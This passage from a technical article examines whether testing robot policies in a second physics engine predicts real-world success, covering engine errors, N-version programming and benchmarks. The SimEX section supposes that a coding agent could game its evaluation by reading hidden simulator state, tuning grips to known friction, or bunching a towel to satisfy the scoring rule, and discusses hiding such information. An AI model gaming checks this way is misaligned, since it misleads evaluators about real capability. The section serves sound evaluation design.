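Wrong masses also matter for the objects a robot handles. In *SO-101 Bench*, the policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and so easier to knock out of place. *SO-101 Bench* attributes most of the low success on such tasks to this difference. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, for example, a 500 g bin withstands a push of 1.5 N before it slides, and a 100 g bin only 0.3 N. A second engine that loaded the same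 heavy bin would probably have produced the same 9 of 9.

Engines can also inherit errors from the simulator around them. Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, simulated ten recorded tasks of a real robot arm. They used PyBullet and four engines inside the simulator V-REP, one of which was Newton Dynamics, an older engine unrelated to today's Newton. Their error measure adds the average distance between the real and simulated wrist to the distance between the object's real and simulated final positions. The table shows two of the tasks with rolling objects:

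| Engine | Error, first task | Error, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet 2.78 in V-REP | 0.297 | 0.603 |
| Bullet 2.83 in V-REP | 0.303 | 0.610 |
| ODE in V-REP | 0.291 | 0.597 |
| Newton Dynamics in V-REP | 0.291 | 0.598 |
| PyBullet | 491 | 503 |
| PyBullet after tuning | 0.051 | 0.055 |

After an optimiser tuned 31 parameters against the recordings, PyBullet came closer to reality on both tasks than any of the other four engines, although the default results would have suggested that it was broken and the others were right. The other four engines' similar errors don't prove that the objects in V-REP all ended up in the same wrong place, but a common cause is likely because these engines shared V-REP's interface and default time step of 50 ms.

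Tuning improved the best result on every task, by 14% to 91%. No engine was best on every task. Newton Dynamics was the most accurate when the arm moved without touching anything, and PyBullet was the most accurate on three of the four rolling tasks.

### Different names for the same contact model

Two engines also share approximations if one is a version of the other. Current documentation gives this picture:

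| From | To | Does the contact model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim or Isaac Lab with default settings | No, all use PhysX |
| MuJoCo | MuJoCo Warp | No, apart from a few missing options |
| MuJoCo Warp | Isaac Lab on Newton with its default solver | No, Newton runs MuJoCo Warp |
| MuJoCo Playground on MuJoCo Warp | mjlab | No, both run MuJoCo Warp |
| Isaac Lab on PhysX | Isaac Lab on Newton | Yes |
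| Newton's MuJoCo solver | Newton's Kamino solver | Yes |

Google DeepMind and NVIDIA's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)* lists the toolkits MuJoCo Playground and mjlab, along with Isaac Lab, as ways to train robot policies on the MJWarp engine. According to NVIDIA's *Release notes*, Isaac Sim 6.2 includes Newton 1.6.1 with MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp 3.12.0. A team could therefore train in NVIDIA's simulator and test in Google DeepMind's with the same contact model both times.

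PhysX has gained features since Isaac Gym. The *Isaac Lab* paper (2025) mentions closed-loop mechanisms, joints that copy the motion of other joints, and soft objects. These let engineers model more kinds of robots and objects, but PhysX still computes the contact between a walking robot's feet and the floor.

Abuelsamen warns, "Naming a simulator no longer names its physics," and asks researchers to report the engine and solver as well. If a paper mentions only Isaac Lab, readers can't tell whether the experiments used PhysX or MuJoCo Warp, which produce different contact errors.

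Even when two engines use different contact models, developers may have tuned them to agree. Isaac Lab's *PhysX Backend* describes PhysX as the reference for behaviour, against which the developers measure the other engines. This is a sensible way to find software bugs, but the more closely they tune Newton's tasks to behave like PhysX, the less extra evidence a pass in Newton provides.

Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison* warns that PhysX can feel "grippier" than MuJoCo Warp at the same friction coefficient, and suggests raising the coefficient when moving a manipulation task to MuJoCo Warp. If the original coefficient was measured on the real object, raising it could hide a grip that is too weak to hold that object.

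*Solver Comparison* describes PhysX's friction cone as always pyramidal, but NVIDIA's account of the TGS solver suggests a round limit. An engineer can check which is right by pressing a simulated block onto the floor with 100 N, at a friction coefficient of 0.6, and pulling it at 45 degrees to the friction axes. The block should start to slide at about 60 N with a round limit, 42 N with an inscribed pyramid and 85 N with a box-shaped limit. If both engines use a box-shaped limit with the same axes, the robot that sets off diagonally for extra grip will pass in both.

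### 550 tosses of a real cube

Finding the errors that engines share requires measurements of real objects. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) used 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube, 10 cm wide and weighing 0.37 kg, onto a wooden table. They measured the cube's friction coefficient as 0.18 by tilting the surface until the cube slid.

They started each simulated toss from the recorded position and velocity, and ran it in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet. For each engine, an optimiser then searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that brought the simulated tosses closest to the real ones. With those values, the average errors were:

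| Engine | Best-fit friction | Position error, as a share of the cube's width | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5% | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1% | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9% | 16.5° |

All three engines reproduced the overall motion well, with average position errors of 1.4 to 2.5 cm. Drake and Bullet were about equally accurate, although Bullet's fitted friction coefficient was 3.6 times Drake's. The error was sensitive to friction in every engine, so the differences between the fitted values are meaningful. Each engine probably has other errors during impacts, which its fitted friction coefficient compensates for.

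At the measured value of 0.18, the cube would probably stop too soon in Drake and slide too far in Bullet. This is a favourable case for cross-engine validation, because a policy that pushes cubes accurately in both engines has handled errors in opposite directions.

The engines reproduced bouncing less well. The real cube left the table at about an eighth of its impact speed, so a cube dropped flat from 30 cm would bounce only 5 mm. Drake and Bullet produced even less bounce. On most tosses the difference hardly mattered, but sometimes the real cube bounced and settled on a different face while the simulated one slid. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but its impacts were too soft, lasted too long and let the cube sink too far into the table. Changing MuJoCo's settings could fix individual tosses but didn't reduce the average error.

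All three engines failed to reproduce some of the tosses. In many of these, the cube hit the table with an edge or corner while sliding, but Acosta and colleagues found no property that reliably distinguished these tosses from the others. A policy that drops parts into a tray and depends on how they land could pass in all three engines and still fail with real parts.

An input error shared by all the engines is hard to notice, as the cube's published inertia shows. The value is 0.0081 kg·m², but a 10 cm cube of that mass can't exceed 0.0019 kg·m², even with all its mass at the corners. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point in the paper, since 0.00081 would be plausible. But if the wrong number had gone into all three model files, the engines' results would have agreed even though the cube was physically impossible.

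Acosta and colleagues also considered Isaac Gym but left it out because it didn't let users change how soft its contacts were. Without that adjustment, its accuracy on the cube data was "quite poor". Many of the walking policies that researchers later tested in MuJoCo were trained in Isaac Gym.

The results apply to the engine versions of that time. Drake then used the TAMSI solver, whereas its newer SAP solver uses the convex contact model described earlier. MuJoCo has gained new integrators. PhysX in Isaac Lab has a bounce setting for each material, but by default it suppresses bounces at impact speeds below about 0.5 m/s, the speed reached after a 1.3 cm fall. MuJoCo Warp has no such threshold. The cube recordings are public, so anyone could repeat the test with current versions.

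### Landings of the robot Cassie

Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, after jumps. They used only Drake and MuJoCo because Bullet had no built-in way to include the inertia of the motors and gears, which matters a lot for this robot. Each simulation covered 50 ms around the landing, so that errors in the robot model had little time to build up. They used the torques measured at the motors instead of the commanded ones, which removed motor delays from the comparison.

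Both engines captured how fast the body slowed as the legs took the load. Their best-fit friction coefficients were nearly the same, 0.45 in Drake and 0.43 in MuJoCo. But the feet didn't slip, so almost any sufficiently large coefficient would have worked, and an easy manoeuvre like this can hide differences between the engines.

When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated robot twisted around the contact points more sharply than the real one did, in both Drake and MuJoCo. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the real feet touched the ground over an area, which resists twisting, while both simulations treated each contact as a point. No setting of friction, stiffness or damping fixed the error. If a policy had learned to turn by pivoting on its heels, both engines would have made the turn too easy.

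### Why more engines stop helping

A simple model shows how shared approximations limit the method. Let s be the share of exploits that rest on approximations common to the training engine and every test engine. No test engine exposes these. Suppose that each test engine also misses a fraction q of the remaining exploits, and that the engines miss them independently. A proportion qⁿ of the remainder then gets past n test engines, so the total share missed is

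$$m(n) = s + (1-s)\,q^n.$$

With s = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Test engines | Exploits missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 40.6% |
| 3 | 40.06% |
| Any number | at least 40% |

Out of 100 exploits, the first test engine catches 54 and the second catches about 5 more. The second adds little because 40 of the 46 exploits that the first missed depend on approximations the engines share. Reducing s, the fraction of exploits that depend on shared approximations, helps more than adding engines. If a more realistic test engine halves s to 0.2, it misses 28% of exploits on its own, while ordinary engines miss at least 40% no matter how many are used.

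Nobody has measured s or q, so these figures only illustrate the argument. The share s also depends on which engines are compared. For contact exploits, it should be close to 1 between MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp, and much lower between PhysX and Drake.

The assumption of independence is probably also too generous. Suppose half of the detectable exploits are so obvious that every engine catches them, and each engine misses 20% of the rest. The average miss rate is still 10%, but two engines together miss 2% of the detectable exploits instead of 1%. Whenever some exploits are harder to catch than others, extra engines help less than the formula predicts.

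### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program.

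The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Some forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the vertex between the other two points or at one end. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which had been debugged in earlier use.

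*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors and found the same pattern. If the Rust programs had failed independently, about 6 tests would have had joint failures, according to Shape of Code. The actual number was 424. Shared faults reduced the benefit of combining several versions, but the combined results were still more reliable on average.

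Developers of physics engines read the same papers and borrow methods from one another, which the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment were told not to do. This could make the engines' errors more alike than those in the students' programs. But the developers also deliberately chose different contact models, so some of their errors differ. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of s for physics engines, though it does show that separate development teams aren't enough to make errors independent.

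### Does a pass predict success on hardware?

Isaac Lab's guide claims that policies that pass a test in a second engine are much more likely to succeed on real robots. To test this claim, a team would have to run both passing and failing policies on the same robot. Few teams do, because the purpose of the check is to avoid running bad policies on hardware.

Isaac Lab's developers offer little evidence. According to Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend*, they moved policies between PhysX and Newton in both directions and ran one Newton-trained policy on a Unitree G1. This shows the approach can work, but they report no failure rate for comparison.

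Zhao and colleagues got all five of their humanoid tasks to work on hardware using a process that included a MuJoCo check. They report no hardware trials of policies that failed the check. During development, their main problems on hardware came from motor modelling, contact, and motions too aggressive for real motors.

*GBC* (2025), a study of humanoid imitation, reports no hardware result for the policy it tested in MuJoCo, but takes the successful test as a sign of "strong potential for sim-to-real deployment". That is too optimistic, because both simulators may idealise the robot's motors.

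Eaton's ten robot kicks are a rare direct test of the claim. The results support it, but the kicks came from a single evolutionary run on one robot.

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, provide the most detailed evidence. They trained the G1 to walk in Isaac Gym, scored checkpoints from late in training in MuJoCo, and then scored the same checkpoints on the real robot. To compare the two rankings they used Spearman's correlation,

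$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of policies and $d_i$ is the difference between policy i's ranks in MuJoCo and on the robot. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 the reverse order.

| Test on the robot | Policies | Score used for ranking | Correlation with MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place | 13 | Overall performance | below 0.25 |
| Walking over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs | 5 | Overall performance | 1.0 |
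| Walking over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs | 5 | Stability of the torso | −0.3 |

The last two rows cover the same five policies on the same obstacles and differ only in the score. MuJoCo's prediction was perfect for one score and useless for the other, so a policy's rank in MuJoCo for one quality may be no guide to its rank for another. When the robot stepped in place, the training reward from Isaac Gym was an even worse predictor than MuJoCo, with a negative correlation.

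The samples are small. With 13 policies, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.35 to 0.7. With five, a correlation of −0.3 is compatible with almost any true value, and even a perfect ranking would occur by luck once in 120 times. All the checkpoints also came from late in training, when the reward had levelled off, so they may have been about equally good. MuJoCo could still be good at catching policies that fall over, even if it is poor at ranking ones of similar quality.

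For the same reason, a low correlation between simulated and real performance doesn't prove that a policy exploited the simulator. The 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes a measure by Kadian and colleagues in which a correlation near zero indicates such exploitation. Random noise among similar policies could also produce a correlation near zero.

To improve the ranking, Khor and Weng propose a different score, the lowest average reward a policy could get if the robot divided its time differently among the simulated states, with k limiting how different the division can be. This raised the correlation for stepping in place to 0.55 at best, with k = 2.5. But they could identify the best k only by looking at the real ranking, which a team wouldn't have in advance.

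They also offer a proof that the new score never ranks policies worse than the ordinary one does. The proof assumes that reweighting reduces the variance of the reward, which it doesn't always do. If a policy earns a reward of 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, the variance is 0.09, and reweighting the two groups of states equally raises it to 0.25.

For robot arms, the evidence comes from comparing one simulator with reality, and how well they agree varies by task. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), success in Isaac Lab correlated with real success at 0.65 for pushing a T-shaped block, but only 0.24 for routing a rope. Ropes bend, so their motion depends heavily on physics that rigid-body engines leave out. *SO-101 Bench* is more encouraging, because comparisons between its policies carried over to the real arm.

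### More likely than what?

Isaac Lab's claim can be true and still promise less than it seems to. Suppose that 80 of 100 policies would work on the robot and the other 20 rely on exploits that would fail there. The test engine passes 95% of the sound policies and, as in the example above, misses 46% of the exploits:

| | Would work on the robot | Would fail on the robot | Share that would work |
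|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Passed the test | 76 | 9.2 | 89% |
| Failed the test | 4 | 10.8 | 27% |

A policy that passes is more than three times as likely to work as one that fails, but its chance of working is only 89%, compared with 80% for an untested policy. Also requiring a pass in a second test engine would raise that chance to about 90%, but the number of sound policies rejected would rise from 4 to 8 if the engines reject them independently.

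These false rejections are easy to overlook because a rejected policy rarely reaches the robot. One example is the policy mentioned earlier, which nearly always succeeded on the robot but mostly failed in simulation. A team could estimate its false rejection rate by occasionally running a rejected policy on the robot, with a safety harness and low torque limits.

### Test engines that include what training left out

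Testing in a second engine can expose more weaknesses if that engine models something the training engine omits. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* describes walking policies for the humanoid TOCABI that were trained in Isaac Gym, then tested in MuJoCo with added joint stiffness, an effect missing from training. Of three policies trained with ordinary domain randomization, two collapsed and the third reached a speed of 0.00 m/s. Changing the engine without adding joint stiffness couldn't have exposed this weakness.

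A separate robot model can help in the same way. *Booster Lab* tests its policies in MuJoCo and then in Webots, another simulator, using the robot model and interface intended for deployment. Mistakes in the training model may show up there. It also uses failures in either simulator to improve the next round of training, so neither remains an independent test for later policies.

Morgenstein and his colleagues went further with Apollo, a large humanoid made by Apptronik. They first trained a walking policy in Isaac Lab on a deliberately simple model that left out the closed loops in the legs, joint friction, delays, and limits on torque and speed. Their MuJoCo model, which they checked against the real robot, includes the closed loops and uses the same high motor gains as the hardware.

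Apollo's size helps explain the simple model. If a robot is scaled up c times in every direction, the gain its motors need to hold it up grows roughly as c⁴, but their maximum torque grows only as c³. A robot twice the size therefore needs about 16 times the gain but has only 8 times the torque. The random movements of early training push its motors to their limits much sooner, which slows learning. Lower gains avoid this in training but don't work well on the real robot.

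While the Isaac Lab policy trained, a second network learned to predict the robot's next joint angles and body positions. The team then trained a new policy in MuJoCo to imitate those predictions and ran it on Apollo without further training. Because the final policy was trained in MuJoCo, MuJoCo was not a held-out test of it. Morgenstein reports that policies from this MuJoCo model transfer reliably, but gives no success rates and no comparison with an uncalibrated model.

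The case still supports calibration over adding engines. MuJoCo was useful because of the work on the robot model, and Morgenstein notes that both simulations could even run on the same engine. A team with a calibrated model could also use it to test policies trained elsewhere, provided the two robot models accept the same commands.

A few hardware trials can show where simulation goes wrong. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes a method that tries a few gaits on the robot and measures how far each departs from its simulated motion. A statistical model then predicts this gap for untested gaits, and the search favours gaits with a small predicted gap. A gait optimised only in simulation covered 1.29 m in ten seconds in the simulator but 0.41 m on the real quadruped. The new method's gait covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, after 200,000 simulated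 trials and 11 real ones.

These trials can reveal shared errors because the real robot makes none of the engines' approximations. But calibration is reliable only near the conditions where the team took measurements. Bullet matched the cube tosses when its friction was set to twice the measured value, and that setting could be badly wrong for a slowly pushed cube. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about using real trials to correct simulated success rates, and advises rechecking the correction whenever the policy or conditions change.

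## Use in robotics tools, benchmarks and research

### From Humanoid-Gym to Isaac Lab 3.0

By 2024, humanoid researchers were combining a second engine with measurements from hardware. Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) released *Humanoid-Gym*, open-source software that trains a humanoid in Isaac Gym and then runs the finished policy in MuJoCo. They call this order the standard procedure. Isaac Gym simulated 8,192 robots at once on a graphics processor, while MuJoCo, which they considered slower but more accurate, ran only the finished policy.

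Gu and colleagues also calibrated MuJoCo against the real robot. When the legs followed a sine wave, the curves from MuJoCo and the robot nearly coincided. During five seconds of walking, the simulated left knee and ankle moved more like the real ones in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym. The policies crossed flat and uneven ground in MuJoCo, then walked on two real humanoids, 1.2 m and 1.65 m tall, without further training. However, they give no success rate or tracking error for either engine, so readers cannot calculate a transfer drop from their results.

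*From Language to Locomotion* (2025), a study of humanoids that follow written instructions, uses the same sequence and calls it established practice. It also cites Humanoid-Gym as having shown that MuJoCo's dynamics are more realistic than Isaac Gym's, which overstates the result. Gu and colleagues compared Isaac Gym with a MuJoCo model that they had fitted to the robot, and they describe no such fitting for Isaac Gym, so MuJoCo's advantage may have come from the fitting.

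Other frameworks let users choose among several simulators. LeCAR-Lab's *HumanoidVerse* keeps the simulator, task and learning algorithm in separate modules, so users can switch between Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis. Only a switch to or from Genesis changes the physics engine, since the other two both run on PhysX. *LeggedGym-Ex* offers the same three simulators for legged robots. It presents them as alternatives for training, and its advice on choosing one covers training speed, rendering and soft materials.

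*RoboVerse* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers robot arms as well as humanoids. Its MetaSim interface describes a task in a common format and runs it in whichever simulator the user selects. In RoboVerse's *Humanoid Locomotion*, users name the simulator in the command that starts training. They can run the policy again in a different simulator by naming that one instead, but this is optional.

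NVIDIA presented Isaac Lab 3.0 at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) lists switching between PhysX and Newton among the release's features. Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends* describes PhysX as the stable default and Newton, with MuJoCo Warp as its solver, as a beta version. A third option, OvPhysX, is an experimental way of running PhysX, so it doesn't add another engine. The user picks one engine for the whole simulation, and a task can run in a second engine only if the task's developer has supplied settings for it.

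Isaac Lab's guides treat the cross-engine check as a normal stage of development. The *Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* guide assumes that a policy has passed the check before it goes onto a robot. But users have to start the check with a separate script, and the guide to the check gives no scores. That guide covers more than an earlier version, which included three robots and only policies trained in PhysX.

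| Tool | Engines | Cross-engine run | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-Gym | PhysX, MuJoCo | Part of the standard procedure | Motion plots and demonstrations, no transfer scores |
| HumanoidVerse | PhysX, Genesis | Possible | A comparison of features with other frameworks |
| RoboVerse | Several, through MetaSim | Possible | Benchmarks for imitation and reinforcement learning |
| Isaac Lab 3.0 | PhysX, Newton | Recommended but optional | Robots tested, no transfer scores |

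According to Isaac Lab's *Newton Physics Integration*, the developers also used such transfers to validate Newton itself, so the same run can test the engine instead of the policy.

Some teams rely on one engine. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system built on MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. Policies trained in it ran on physical quadrupeds, humanoids, a robot hand and an arm without further training. Now that MuJoCo is also fast enough for training, speed is a weaker reason to train in one engine and check in another.

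### Testing a policy and repeating its training

Researchers use "transfer" for two experiments. In cross-engine validation, they test the same policy in two engines and compare the scores, which lie in the same row of the transfer matrix. In the other experiment, they use the same method to train a policy in each engine, test each policy in the engine it was trained in, and compare the scores, which lie on the diagonal of the matrix.

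The second experiment shows whether a training method works in more than one engine. It provides little evidence about exploits, because each policy may have learned to exploit the engine it was trained in. A method could score well in both engines and still produce policies that fail whenever they are run in a different engine.

*PhySA* shows how easily these questions get mixed up. It trains a simulated humanoid to walk smoothly by adjusting penalties on its joints. The table compares its joint acceleration with that of Prompt2Policy, an earlier method. A negative number means smoother motion.

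| Condition | Runs | Change in joint acceleration | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, main result | 1 | −59.5% | – |
| MuJoCo, repeated from scratch | 3 | −7.2% | 0.45 |
| Isaac Lab | 3 | −2.2% | 0.71 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness term 50 times larger | 5 | −1.0% | 0.91 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness term 60 times larger | 5 | −1.1% | 0.87 |

The improvement shrank by 57 percentage points from the first row to the third, and 52 of those points were lost before the engine changed from MuJoCo. Chance may explain much of this, but the training also differed. In the main run, each method continued from a policy it had already trained for 10 million steps, while the three repeats started from scratch.

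*PhySA* attributes the poor result in Isaac Lab mainly to differences in how the engines integrate motion, citing the time-step effect mentioned earlier, which raised joint acceleration in MuJoCo almost fivefold. But that effect doesn't show that changing engines removed the method's advantage, because the three repeats in MuJoCo had not established one. To test the explanation, the team would need to train both methods several times at each time step and compare the gaps between them.

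It is also unclear which experiment produced the −2.2%, because *PhySA* describes it both as the result of a transferred policy and as a replication. The two rows below it must involve new training, since changing a reward can't affect a finished policy.

Repeating a training method can also introduce translation mistakes, because the reward has to be copied too. *PhySA* changed both the robot and the engine when it tried the method on the Unitree G1. The original reward gave a bonus for keeping the torso above 1.1 m, but the G1 is only 0.793 m tall, so it never received the bonus. After a correction, the bonus applied 94% of the time, but the average improvement was still only 1.7%. The best result in a search over 38 settings was 4.8%, with a p-value of 0.04. Among 38 independent tests of a method with no effect, about two would reach 0.05 by chance.

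### A second simulator in place of the robot

A second simulator can also replace the robot when an experiment needs too many trials to run on hardware. In SimEX, Hu and colleagues did this to test AI coding agents that write robot-control programs. They compared seven methods on 21 tasks, with 25 scored trials per method on each task, for a total of 3,675. At roughly two minutes per trial, the rate in their hardware sessions, these trials would have taken over 120 hours on a real robot, not counting practice trials.

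The agent practised moving plates and scanning barcodes in MuJoCo, with Isaac Sim standing in for the real robot. It practised folding towels in FLASH, a simulator for soft objects, with MuJoCo Warp's soft-body simulation as the stand-in. The two simulators in each pair had different contact solvers, object models and rendering. The table compares programs transferred directly to the stand-in with SimEX programs that the agent could repair during five practice trials there. The robot columns show the same comparison on hardware, where the repairs used five real trials.

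| Task | Stand-in, no repairs | Stand-in, after repairs | Robot, no repairs | Robot, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | 27% | 94% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Towels | 36% | 67% | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Barcodes | 1% | 85% | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The stand-in correctly predicted that unrepaired programs would mostly fail and that SimEX's repairs would help greatly. It was less reliable for individual success rates. Two versions of folding a towel in half succeeded in 19 of 50 trials in the stand-in, while a similar task succeeded in 8 of 10 on the robot. Each row's stand-in figure is an average over seven tasks and its robot figure comes from one task, so the columns can't be compared exactly.

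Hu and colleagues gave the agent the same camera images and task outcomes that it would get from a real robot, but hid the internal state and source code of the simulator standing in for the robot. The agent changes its program in response to the test, so if it could see the internal state, it could write a program that reads a plate's exact position from the simulator's memory. On a real robot, the program has to find the plate with a camera. The agent could also look up the friction coefficient and choose a grip that barely holds at that value.

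Access to the scoring code would give an agent another shortcut. In one towel task, an attempt counts as a success if the towel's footprint along one axis shrinks to 62% or less of its flat size. An agent that knew this rule could bunch the towel up instead of folding it. For another task, Hu and colleagues added a rule that rejects piles.

The agent's instructions also forbid programs from using hidden object positions, but withholding the positions is safer than relying on the agent to obey. Hiding an engine's source code achieves less when that code is public, as PhysX's is, because the agent may have learned it in training. The test's own friction values, object positions and scoring code are more worth protecting.

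Even with all of this hidden, the repairs adapt the programs to the stand-in simulator, so measuring how well they work in an unfamiliar simulator would require a third. Stronger agents may need fewer clues. On the barcode tasks, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate after repairs from 67% to 82%.

### Why manipulation is behind locomotion

SimEX is unusual because most routine checks are for walking robots. Isaac Lab's transfer script, for instance, is written for the observation layout of a locomotion task. Manipulation probably needs the check more, since grasps depend so heavily on contact. Docca describes a shift in robotics research from locomotion to manipulation, so the shortage of routine checks for manipulation matters more than it did.

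One obstacle to cross-engine validation is converting the scene. A walking test needs a robot and some ground, while a manipulation benchmark may need thousands of objects, each with a mass, a friction coefficient and a collision shape. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) counts about 5,500 objects in RoboVerse. Software is making the conversion easier. Isaac Lab 3.0 separates the settings that all engines share from those specific to one, so the same description of an object can work in PhysX and Newton. Isaac Sim 6.2 includes a converter from MuJoCo's format to USD. Someone still has to check the converted objects, for example to confirm that a mug has an opening and a handle that the gripper can hold.

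Rendering is harder to separate from the physics. According to Isaac Lab, PhysX and Newton support different renderers, so a camera-based policy may fail after a switch because objects look different, even if the contact physics is fine. Humanoid-Gym's policy uses no camera data. Its input is 705 numbers, 47 for each of 15 frames, while a single 224 by 224 colour image contains about 150,000.

An engineer can check whether the test engine's images caused a policy to fail by drawing the robot and objects with the training renderer, using their positions from the test engine at every step, and giving the policy those images instead. If the policy then succeeds, the test engine's images were the problem. If it still fails, the physics or the interface is the more likely cause.

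Speed is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Docca reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained a camera-guided robot hand up to 2.5 times as fast as Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX, though the framework's version changed along with the engine. For some policies, the physics hardly affects the running time. When Hu and colleagues let a coding agent control the arm directly, the agent spent 40 minutes per attempt waiting for the AI model's answers, so a hundred attempts run one after another would include about 67 hours of waiting in any engine.

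Existing tools also influence the choice of test engine. Morgenstein chose MuJoCo to validate Apollo's policies because it runs on many kinds of computer, needs less computing power and fits the software his team already used.

Drake and Bullet are much less common as test engines for learned walking policies. Drake is mainly a tool for planning and model-based control, though the Toyota Research Institute also uses it to evaluate learned manipulation policies. Bullet is still used in older benchmarks such as CALVIN, in which a robot arm follows written instructions. It was also one of the four engines that supplied training data for PaletteSim.

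### Benchmarks and leaderboards

As of December 2026, no major robotics benchmark or leaderboard appears to score its entries in a second physics engine. The evidence is thinner for RoboCasa365, RoboLab and MolmoSpaces than for RoboDojo, so one of those three may be an exception.

*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose manipulation policies, pairs simulated tests with tests on real robots. It compares itself with other benchmarks by features such as the number of tasks, two-armed robots and real-world testing, but not by scoring in a second engine. To check whether its hardware results were stable, *RoboDojo* repeated the real-world evaluation of three policies three times.

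*RoboValue* (2026) tests models that judge how well a robot is progressing with a task. It has 15 simulated tasks adapted from RoboDojo and 20 real ones. Its harder tests change the robot or the scene's appearance, lighting and clutter, but not the physics engine.

A benchmark can use several simulators without running any task in more than one. The manipulation survey puts CortexBench in this group because CortexBench combines existing benchmarks that each have their own simulator and share no common interface. RoboHive and RoboVerse do provide a common interface, which is the harder part of what scoring policies in a second engine would require.

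Good results on several leaderboards don't amount to a cross-engine test, because tasks and scoring rules differ between leaderboards. NVIDIA's robot model GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on RoboCasa365, RoboLab, RoboDojo and MolmoSpaces, according to Docca, but a lower score on one of them can't be attributed to its engine. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), which describes software for training and running robot policies, advises against comparing success rates directly across benchmarks. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) also criticizes inconsistent task definitions and the variation in policy outputs, which range from joint speeds to whole predefined movements.

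### What a benchmark would have to publish

Scoring in a second engine could change which entry wins. Take two made-up entries:

| Entry | Success in the first engine | Success in the second engine | Transfer drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 61% | 31 points |
| B | 88% | 85% | 3 points |

A leaderboard with only the first engine puts A on top. The second column suggests that B is the safer choice for a robot, provided that the test is sound. To let outsiders judge that, the benchmark would have to publish:

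- the version, solver, time step and contact settings of each engine, together with the robot and object files
- the renderer used in each run
- the control rate, reference frames, action format, input scaling and camera order
- the starting states and the result of every episode in both engines
- the scores of reference policies trained in each engine
- what entrants could see of the second engine, whether they could train in it, and how often they could submit

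Without the reference policies, nobody could tell whether A's 61% comes from a weak policy or a harder task.

If a benchmark published the second engine's settings, entrants could copy the setup and train in it, so the engine would no longer be held out. The organizers could keep the exact settings and starting states private while a round is open, limit the number of submissions, and publish everything when the round closes. The next round would need new settings, and preferably a different engine.
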